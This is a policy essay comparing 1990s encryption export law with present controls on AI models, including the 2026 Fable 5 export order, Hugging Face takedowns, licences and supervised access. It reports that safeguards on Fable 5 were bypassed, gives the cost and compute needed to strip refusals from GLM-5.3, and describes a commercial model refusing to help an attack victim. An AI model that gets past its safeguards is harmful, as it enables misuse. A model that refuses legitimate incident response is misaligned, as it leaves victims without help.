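On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which governments and companies are adopting because they expect it to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.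 The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the standards, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

Publishing this attack looks sensible. It needs a powerful quantum computer, so criminals can't use it now, but cryptographers can start checking which other systems it threatens. Keeping it secret would have let organisations spend money on designs that might later turn out to be weak.

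In the same week, American officials urged organisations to replace older cryptography faster because of other discoveries, which remain unpublished. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that Britain's cyber security agency had confirmed these were separate from Anthropic's lattice results. The unpublished discoveries concern cryptography already in use, although American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

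Withholding the details is easier to justify in this case, since an attacker might use them before most organisations could respond. But outsiders can't check how serious the discoveries are, and a company must decide whether to spend money because of an official warning. Other researchers, and their AI models, also learn from the warning that there is something to find. Large organisations often need years to replace their cryptography, so they can't safely wait for the details before they start.

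## Export licensing and the right to publish code

Cryptographers could legally ignore the NSA's voluntary review, but anyone who exported encryption without a licence risked prosecution. Licensing kept strong encryption out of most ordinary software for years, although it was much more effective against companies that sold products than against individuals who published code. Some of those individuals went to court, and their cases are the main American precedents on whether a government may restrict the publication of something that both explains an idea and performs a task.

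### How the licences worked

After the Second World War the United States had two systems of export control. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the government treated all encryption as a munition, even when the buyer was a bank. An American company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad faced the following procedure:

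1. The company applied to the State Department for a licence that named both the product and the customer.
2. The department consulted other agencies, above all the NSA.
3. It could refuse even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere. The dual-use rules took foreign suppliers into account, but the munitions law did not.
4. If the company thought its product was civilian, it could ask the State Department to hand the decision to Commerce.

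An answer to an export license application took weeks or months, often longer than a business allowed for buying a major computer system. Software makers also sold through resellers, so many of them could not name the final customer.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on a quicker route to export approval. It covered products that used either of two approved ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. A 56-bit DES key has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years.

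Forty-bit encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but it was still a nuisance for the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau argue that if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used weak encryption, the agency could not have sorted them quickly enough.

In 1996 President Clinton moved export licensing for most civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, so many people expected little to change. For 1997 and 1998, the government let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a new name for the key escrow that had failed with the Clipper chip. In September 1998 it allowed freer export of 56-bit products without that promise, but by then customers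 wanted 128-bit encryption.

The main relaxation came on 14 January 2000, when key length largely stopped mattering. A company could export a mass-market product after a single government review, or after 30 days if the government had not responded. Programmers who posted freely available source code only had to notify the government. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and products for protecting large communications networks, which suited the NSA because national networks were its main targets.

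The administration was under pressure from several sides when Vice President Al Gore announced looser export rules in September 1999. Internet commerce needed encryption, and the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security instead of paying for special versions. A bill to loosen the rules had passed five House committees. By changing the rules itself instead of leaving it to Congress, the administration kept the power to tighten them again.

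### The book and the disk

The licensing system suited products that a company made, packaged and sold. It worked badly for a program that anyone could copy.

Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, used keys far longer than the export rules permitted, and it spread over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, and the case ended without charges or an explanation. MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface chosen to be easy to scan, so a foreign buyer could scan the pages and compile the program. The government did not challenge the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that this is partly why the investigation ended. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why sending the program abroad was a crime when people could legally export it in print.

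In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. He sued and lost in a district court in 1996. The appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over the rules, so it never decided whether treating the book and the disk differently was constitutional.

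The distinction between printed and electronic code had some logic, because typing in hundreds of lines takes time and one wrong character can ruin a cipher. But retyping would have delayed a competent foreign programmer by days at most, and a scanner shortened the delay further. The Commerce Department kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict books that were easy to scan, so publishers could not be sure whether their books were exempt.

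The department also treated posting encryption software on the internet as exporting it, unless whoever posted it took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Other software was exempt from the export rules if it was publicly available, came from basic research or was already on sale abroad, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software. According to Diffie and Landau, few people who published code online complied, and the government's legal position was doubtful.

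### What the licences achieved

The licences had a large effect inside the United States, even though the government had no general power to limit encryption there. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, but producing both was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

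Adding encryption to a finished program was possible but rarely worked well, because security has to fit the rest of the program. Most people used whatever came with their software. The export controls therefore limited ordinary use, even though a determined person could download PGP or buy one of the hundreds of foreign products that surveys found. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, accept that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

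They also say that encryption spread slowly because it was hard to build into communication systems and was of little use to one person until others had it too. The licences were therefore not the only cause of weak security in the 1990s, but some of the weakness they caused lasted until at least 2015, when the FREAK and Logjam attacks exploited the old export ciphers.

A large company had a known address, customers and a lot to lose, and the government could see what it sold and refuse its next export licence. Officials could do much less about a program written by volunteers in several countries. Even if Americans published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add it because they had the source code.

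### Bernstein's case

American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission to publish. Under such a rule, an official who dislikes a publication can delay it indefinitely or refuse it without giving a good reason, and people may censor themselves to avoid trouble. A law that punishes people after they publish must at least define in advance what is illegal.

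As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later wrote instructions in English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of the three, and it said he needed one for all of them. After he sued, the department conceded that the paper was exempt.

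Bernstein was partly making a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption program. The published code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations, because specialists read it to learn exactly how a method works. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer. The majority replied that expression does not lose constitutional protection merely because it can also do something useful.

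The judges then examined the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules contained no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide or to refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. Earlier Supreme Court cases required a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge, so the majority found the system unconstitutional.

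The ruling was narrower than "code is speech", the slogan people often attach to it. The majority stressed that much software is not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. It also left open whether a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review could have been constitutional.

Judge Nelson dissented because he thought most people who received encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it, which made exporting it more like conduct than speech. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic. Judge Bright, who joined the majority, acknowledged that Nelson's view of the code's practical purpose was valid and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

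On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing took place. Diffie and Landau write that the court declared the case moot, while Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post his code. Either way, the withdrawn opinion, which is the best-known ruling on publishing encryption, has no binding force, although other courts have cited its reasoning.

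### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs fell under its export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just changed them. It added that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. *Junger* is therefore a firmer precedent than *Bernstein* on whether code is protected,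 but it settles less about licensing.

A year later, another court allowed a ban on publishing code. Eric Corley's magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits distributing tools for breaking copy protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can deserve constitutional protection but upheld an order against posting the program.

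The law prohibited DeCSS because of what the program did, whatever ideas its code expressed. Courts call such a rule content-neutral and apply a less demanding test. The government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Congress had also defined the prohibited tools in a statute, which a judge applied to Corley after a trial. Bernstein, by contrast, needed permission to publish from an official who could refuse him for almost any reason.

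The copyright law also affected research. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who had broken the protection on digital music and faced threats of liability if he presented his findings. A ban on tools can discourage people from publishing papers if the distinction between a description and a tool is unclear.

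### Applying the cases to a training recipe

A paper about post-training has the strongest protection. Even the State Department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper. To stop an American from publishing a method for removing safeguards, the government would normally have to show that publication would surely cause direct and immediate damage to the country. That would be hard to show, because a reader would still need a capable model and would have to decide to commit a crime.

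Judges have occasionally been more willing to intervene. In 1979 one blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. After a similar article appeared elsewhere, the government had the case declared moot. Diffie and Landau think the government would otherwise have lost.

Training code is source code that specialists read, so both *Bernstein* and *Junger* support protecting it. A ban like the one in *Corley* also would not suit most training code, because the same program can train a model to refuse or to comply, depending on the data, and does nothing harmful on its own. A law against code that could remove safeguards would cover the field's ordinary tools.

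A finished program whose only purpose is to strip refusals from downloaded models looks much more like DeCSS. Both remove a restriction from something the user already has. Congress could probably ban such programs if it defined them carefully and showed that the ban would reduce real harm. The comparison is weakened, though, by the fact that the film studios objected to people decrypting their discs, whereas many developers of open-weight models license people to modify them. A ban would have to be justified by the danger to third parties, and there is still little evidence about how much crime depends on removing refusals.

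None of the three cases concerned a dataset. Safety examples are mostly sentences anyone can read, and the Ninth Circuit thought that Bernstein's English instructions had an even stronger claim to protection than his code. A reference book doesn't lose protection because its readers only look things up, which weakens the objection that people download 86,000 examples to train models and never read them from beginning to end. The government would have a better case against a few rejected answers that contain working instructions for a weapon than against the whole collection.

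### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that distributing model weights generally deserves no First Amendment protection. Programmers write source code partly for one another, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading. People mainly use them to make a computer do something. This makes weights more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion.

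Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because people can learn something from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object would be speech. Rozenshtein allows exceptions for cases where somebody publishes weights to protest regulation, or where a restriction stops people from using a model to express themselves.

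On the other side, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the government in 2024 that courts might find export controls on published weights unconstitutional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, made a similar argument in June 2026. It accepts that AI models raise new questions, but it thinks restricting access to them threatens free expression much as the encryption rules did. It also argues that people need access to good software tools to speak freely.

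EFF's argument about access suits the people who use a model better than the company that publishes it. A stronger argument for publishing is that researchers learn from weights. They have found patterns inside open models that explain some misaligned behaviour, and could not have found them from a paper or the training code. Weights are unreadable without a computer, but so are an astronomer's measurements, and few people would want officials to license the publication of those.

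Rozenshtein answers that weights differ from scientific data because their main use is to run the model. That is persuasive for a finished chatbot that millions of people download, but less so for Olmo's intermediate checkpoints, which are mainly useful to researchers. A court might reasonably protect the release of the checkpoints more than the release of the chatbot, even though both are the same kind of file.

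Whether weights are speech matters most for licensing. If they are not, the First Amendment does not stop Congress from giving officials wide discretion over who may publish them. If they are, a licence that depends on an official's judgement would face the objections in *Bernstein*. A precise ban on weights with a proven dangerous ability might still survive, as the ban on DeCSS did.

### The 2025 rule on weights

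The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly imposed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Published weights were exempt, so a company needed a licence to send its secret weights to a data centre in some countries, but not to post them on the internet.

The exemption for published models followed a principle of export law, which generally leaves published information alone. The encryption rules of the 1990s did not follow that principle. The exemption also avoided a fight over the First Amendment, and the rule protected secrets that companies already wanted to keep. The exemption does look backwards if the only aim is to keep dangerous models away from foreigners.

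Such a rule is fairly easy to apply to American companies, which have few copies of their best weights and keep records of where they are. It does not bind foreign developers, and a licence cannot bring back a stolen copy. The exemption also limited the rule's value, because a customer who could not get closed weights could download the best open ones. The rule therefore made sense only while closed models were well ahead of open ones.

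In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Companies had not yet had to comply, so nobody found out how well the rule would work. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result of the announcement as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

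### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later the same administration imposed a much broader control on two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected security partners.

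On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order included foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the shutdown took only hours.

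Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested.

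### The legal basis of the order

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a licence from one company without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was the first to apply to every foreigner in the world.

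The letter relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the second provision concerns a short list of countries, and the order also covered Canadians and Japanese.

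A more basic question was whether using a hosted model is an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

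Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that access to a model may eventually give away much of its technology, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the export rules for foreigners inside the United States do not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

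Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. This would support blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them.

The letter also raised the problem of discretion that had troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The department issued no such order for rival models with comparable abilities, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so some people suspected that the order was a punishment. There is no proof of that, but clear criteria would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

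Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As with Bernstein, the government relaxed its control before a court could decide whether it was lawful.

### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

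The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

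The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This was a real improvement against one method, but a small benefit from withdrawing the model worldwide, particularly if other models could do the same things.

### A hosted model and its substitutes

The order shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model than a published one. Anthropic was within reach of American law and controlled every copy, so the government did not have to search for violations or track down downloaded copies. Officials could also reverse the decision. Once Zimmermann's program had spread abroad, the government could not have switched it off with a letter. The shutdown stopped people from learning more from Fable 5, though it could not undo what they had learned in its first three days.

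The same control heavily burdened people who had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice or any remedy under their contracts. They recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models in reserve, partly because another government cannot switch them off.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Zhipu released such a model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, under a licence with very few conditions, and advertised access without borders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* dates the release of the weights to a few days later. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the timing a response to the order. Zhipu may have hurried the announcement, but it must have started training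 the model long before 12 June.

GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute, because it was well behind Mythos 5 at hacking. A foreign company that needed help with ordinary programming could easily switch to it, but an attacker who wanted the full ability of Mythos 5 could not. The order therefore had some potential to delay the most serious misuse. It had very little potential to delay the discovery of minor flaws like those in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, an openly available Chinese model, could also find them.

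Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest example of a technology that American export law can control, but once a developer publishes them, the usual exemption for published material applies. Access to a hosted model is easy to stop, but it is doubtful whether the law counts that access as an export.

American rules also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, though the Chinese government could. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models.

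## Control through hosting sites, licences and supervised access

American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but people usually get access to a model through an intermediary. Most download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, and others pay a company to run the model. Governments and companies can act on these intermediaries, or on users, without restricting what anyone may publish.

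These controls vary in whom they reach and how easily people get around them.

| Control | Whom it binds | Who can see a breach? | What can anyone undo? | What could people use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting site's rules | Everyone who uploads there | The site, and the public if the label is honest | The site can delete its own copy | Another site or a private channel |
| Pressure from payment companies | Sites that need card payments | Anyone who visits the site | The site can delete its own copies | Free sites, cryptocurrency |
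| A licence | People the developer can sue | Hardly anyone, unless the user publishes the work | Very little | A model with a looser licence |
| Supervised access | Every customer | The company running the model | The company can end all further use | A comparable open-weight model |
| An offence of making or holding a tool | People within the country | Police, after a search or a tip | Police can seize copies they find | Tools without an obvious criminal purpose |

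### Hugging Face's policy and the October takedown

Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from an archive of companies' terms, quotes the rules. The site can delete a model or close the uploader's account. If users report a model as high-risk, the site can also take milder measures: it can stop promoting the model, ask the uploader to make it private, or put conditions on downloading it.

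In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that other people had marketed for attacks also stayed up. The company did not explain why it removed one model and left the others.

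The policy's wording may be part of the reason. A model without refusals can help someone attack a computer, but that doesn't prove anyone designed it for that purpose. If the site judges design mainly by the label, uploaders will learn to give the same files less provocative labels.

The rule on child abuse and terrorism is broader. According to ConductAtlas, it requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content "could be used" to generate such material. Hugging Face could hardly ban every model that could be used for hacking, because that would remove most of the good programming models.

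To decide whether someone built a tool for making abusive images, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, considers not just the tool's name but also how the project is configured and marketed, what its documentation describes, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users. GitHub is more lenient about hacking tools. It allows code that serves both research and attacks, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face could judge altered models by factors similar to those GitHub uses for image tools, and publish its reasons.

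Ambiguous wording doesn't excuse slow action in clear cases. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site with explicit filenames, made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that some such models remained available for nearly five months despite several removal requests. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) says that AI Forensics, a European research group, tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven produced fake nudes even though the testers didn't try to get past any safeguards.

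### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies got quicker results from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined 221,304 of its models and add-ons and found that 33,804 imitated identifiable people.

In 2025 payment companies demanded changes from the AI site Civitai. It first banned several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Card payments to Civitai still stopped on 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. That month the site also announced a complete ban on models of real people, partly because of new laws in America and Europe. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same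 pressure.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Its users had organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000, roughly a tenth, had been re-uploaded to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Visitors could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity's name and had to know about a separate index.

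Hugging Face could have found many of these copies automatically. Civitai identified each file by its hash, or fingerprint, and the researchers had a list of the hashes of deleted models. A site can compare every new upload with such a list. The check would miss files that had been changed even slightly, but it would catch people who re-upload exact copies in bulk.

Relying on payment companies as regulators is uncomfortable, because they also made Civitai remove sexual content that was legal in many countries, and a site that disagrees with them has no court to appeal to. Their influence also depends on the site selling something. Civitai sold credits for generating images, but people can share models for free on Hugging Face. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the services behind sexual deepfakes, lists cryptocurrency among the ways these businesses take payment.

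### Casual users and determined ones

Kamachee and colleagues argue that deleting models is worthwhile even when copies exist, contrary to a common objection. They cite evidence from online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. Anyone could still find a pirate site, but many people didn't bother. The researchers expect deleting models to reduce deepfakes in a similar way, since many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

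How much it helps to remove a model from the main hosting sites depends on the crime. Suppose 10,000 people would make a fake nude picture of someone they know if it took five minutes, but 8,000 of them would give up if they had to spend an evening looking for the model. Removing it would prevent four-fifths of the harm. Now suppose ten people want help with a biological weapon. All ten would probably spend the evening looking, and any one of them could cause a disaster.

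Takedowns are therefore most useful against harms that many people commit on impulse, and do little against rare, carefully planned ones. Hacking falls in between. A ransomware gang can keep its own copy of a model, but some of the people behind this autumn's cheap attacks might not have looked for a copy if the model had been taken down.

### Meta's ban on military use

A licence states what people may do with a model after downloading it. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use. In June 2024, however, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool based on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024).

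The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said this broke its terms, but it couldn't take the model back or realistically sue a Chinese military institute in a Chinese court. Meta learned of the project only because the researchers published a paper. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use.

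The case shows that Meta couldn't enforce its licence against this user, but not that Llama gave the Chinese army anything important. The researchers had used an old, fairly small model, and the paper doesn't show that anyone deployed the result. Today they could use a more capable Chinese model without needing to break Meta's terms.

Bans on sexual deepfakes in model licences have had no obvious effect either. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten open-weight video models and found that five of the licences mentioned such images. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibited them in two sections, yet the model accounted for 46% of the search results for these models on three pornographic Reddit forums and 24% on three ordinary ones. Wan 2.x, whose licence did not mention them, accounted for 40% and 16%. Most of this material may have been legal, so the figures are only a rough guide to abuse.

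Licences work better on companies with lawyers and reputations. A bank is unlikely to build a product on a model whose terms forbid it. If a hosting site carries a copy that breaks the licence, the developer can also send the site a copyright complaint, although courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. These controls are no use if the licence allows almost everything, as GLM-5.2's does.

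### How supervised access works

A company that hosts a model can enforce its terms directly. It has three main opportunities:

1. Before giving access, it can check a customer's identity, employer and purpose. Toh and Jain would make these checks stricter as models become more capable, with anonymous use of weak models and access to the strongest only for approved organisations.
2. While the customer uses the model, it can record requests, limit their number and look for patterns that suggest an attack.
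3. If it finds misuse, it can close the account, change the safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 took only hours.

With hosted fine-tuning, the company also has to screen the training examples and test the customised model. The altered weights stay on its servers, so it can still delete them if it discovers a problem a month later.

Early image generators show how much difference supervision can make. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service that required registration, blocked celebrity names and explicit requests, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion was released as downloadable weights four months later and quickly became a common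 tool for making such images. But hosting alone is not enough, since Grok was also hosted and generated millions of sexualised images.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of supervised access to a model with hacking abilities. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave defenders a substantial head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone. The count of flaws comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many the organisations had repaired by then.

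The same checks can block honest users when they most need help. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. According to Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), they had to submit large amounts of real attack data, and the attempt failed. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that they switched to GLM-5.2 because a commercial model refused. A filter that checks only the data may be unable to distinguish a victim from the attacker.

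Model companies could reduce this problem by approving security teams before an emergency. Hospitals and small software projects are less likely than banks to have arranged this, so automatic approval for recognised incident-response teams would help. Gomes warns that restrictions without a good supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. That is roughly what happened to Hugging Face, although it was a responsible user of the unsupervised tool.

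Determined attackers can also buy stolen accounts or split a suspicious task across several accounts, but this takes time and risks exposure. Supervised access is therefore the strongest of these controls against both casual and determined users, as long as they can't download an equally good model. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open weights than for a hosted model, because it can't intervene after release.

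### Offences aimed at tools for child abuse imagery

Criminal law can reach people who run a model at home, if the police find them. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the person had produced an image with the tool.

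The offence is narrow enough to exclude ordinary image models. Stable Diffusion can produce illegal pictures, but its developers made it for general use. Somebody who fine-tunes it on abuse images has adapted it for a criminal purpose, and the training data, the filename or messages to other offenders may prove this. Only investigators and authorised testers have an innocent reason to own the resulting model. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test whether models can produce illegal images, because testers who produced one would otherwise risk prosecution.

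Offline use is hard to detect, but offenders often expose themselves by sharing material. In early 2025 police in several countries made dozens of arrests connected to an online community that circulated AI-generated abuse images. An offence of possessing a tool for making such images gives investigators a charge to bring when they find one on a seized computer. It will deter some people but miss careful offenders who never contact anyone.

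This approach transfers poorly to chatbots whose refusals have been removed, because security teams, researchers and teachers all have lawful uses for them. A ban on possession would apply to many people who mean no harm. A law could instead punish supplying an altered model to someone known to be planning a crime. Such a law would not affect most of the altered models on Hugging Face, but it would apply to a person who sells one to a ransomware gang.

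### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power to decide which modifications are significant enough to give someone a provider's duties. A modification counts only if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing used for training. For Olmo 3, with its estimated $2.75 million of computing, the line would be at about $900,000. Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 to remove the refusals from the much larger GLM-5.3. Someone could even repeat Olmo's whole first round of post-training without any safety examples and stay well below the line, since it took only nine of the 56 days.

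The rule makes sense for its main purpose, sparing the thousands of companies that slightly adapt a model from the duties of the company that built it. The amount of computing used in training is also easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. But it doesn't show whether someone has trained the model to drop its safeguards, because that depends on the content of the training rather than the amount.

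Lowering the threshold enough to cover a $4,400 modification would also cover a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters. A better rule would apply to anyone who distributes a model after substantially reducing its refusals, whatever the modification cost. Regulators could check this by testing the original and altered versions on the same requests. They would still see only the models that people publish, and they would have to exempt research.

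### Controlling the hardware

Gomes prefers to put controls into the chips that run AI models. A chip could use a built-in secret key to sign a record of its work, which an inspector could verify. It could also block large jobs that haven't been approved. Such chips would let developers publish weights widely while governments supervised the most demanding uses. Few companies make advanced chips, and copying a chip, unlike copying a file, costs money.

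Supervising access to chips suits the training of a very large model, which needs thousands of chips for weeks. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need 600 chip-hours to do it to GLM-5.3, or about three days on eight chips. Limits strict enough to prevent that would interfere with ordinary research and business, and job records may not show whether the purpose was harmful. Home computers would need the same controls, because they can run smaller models.

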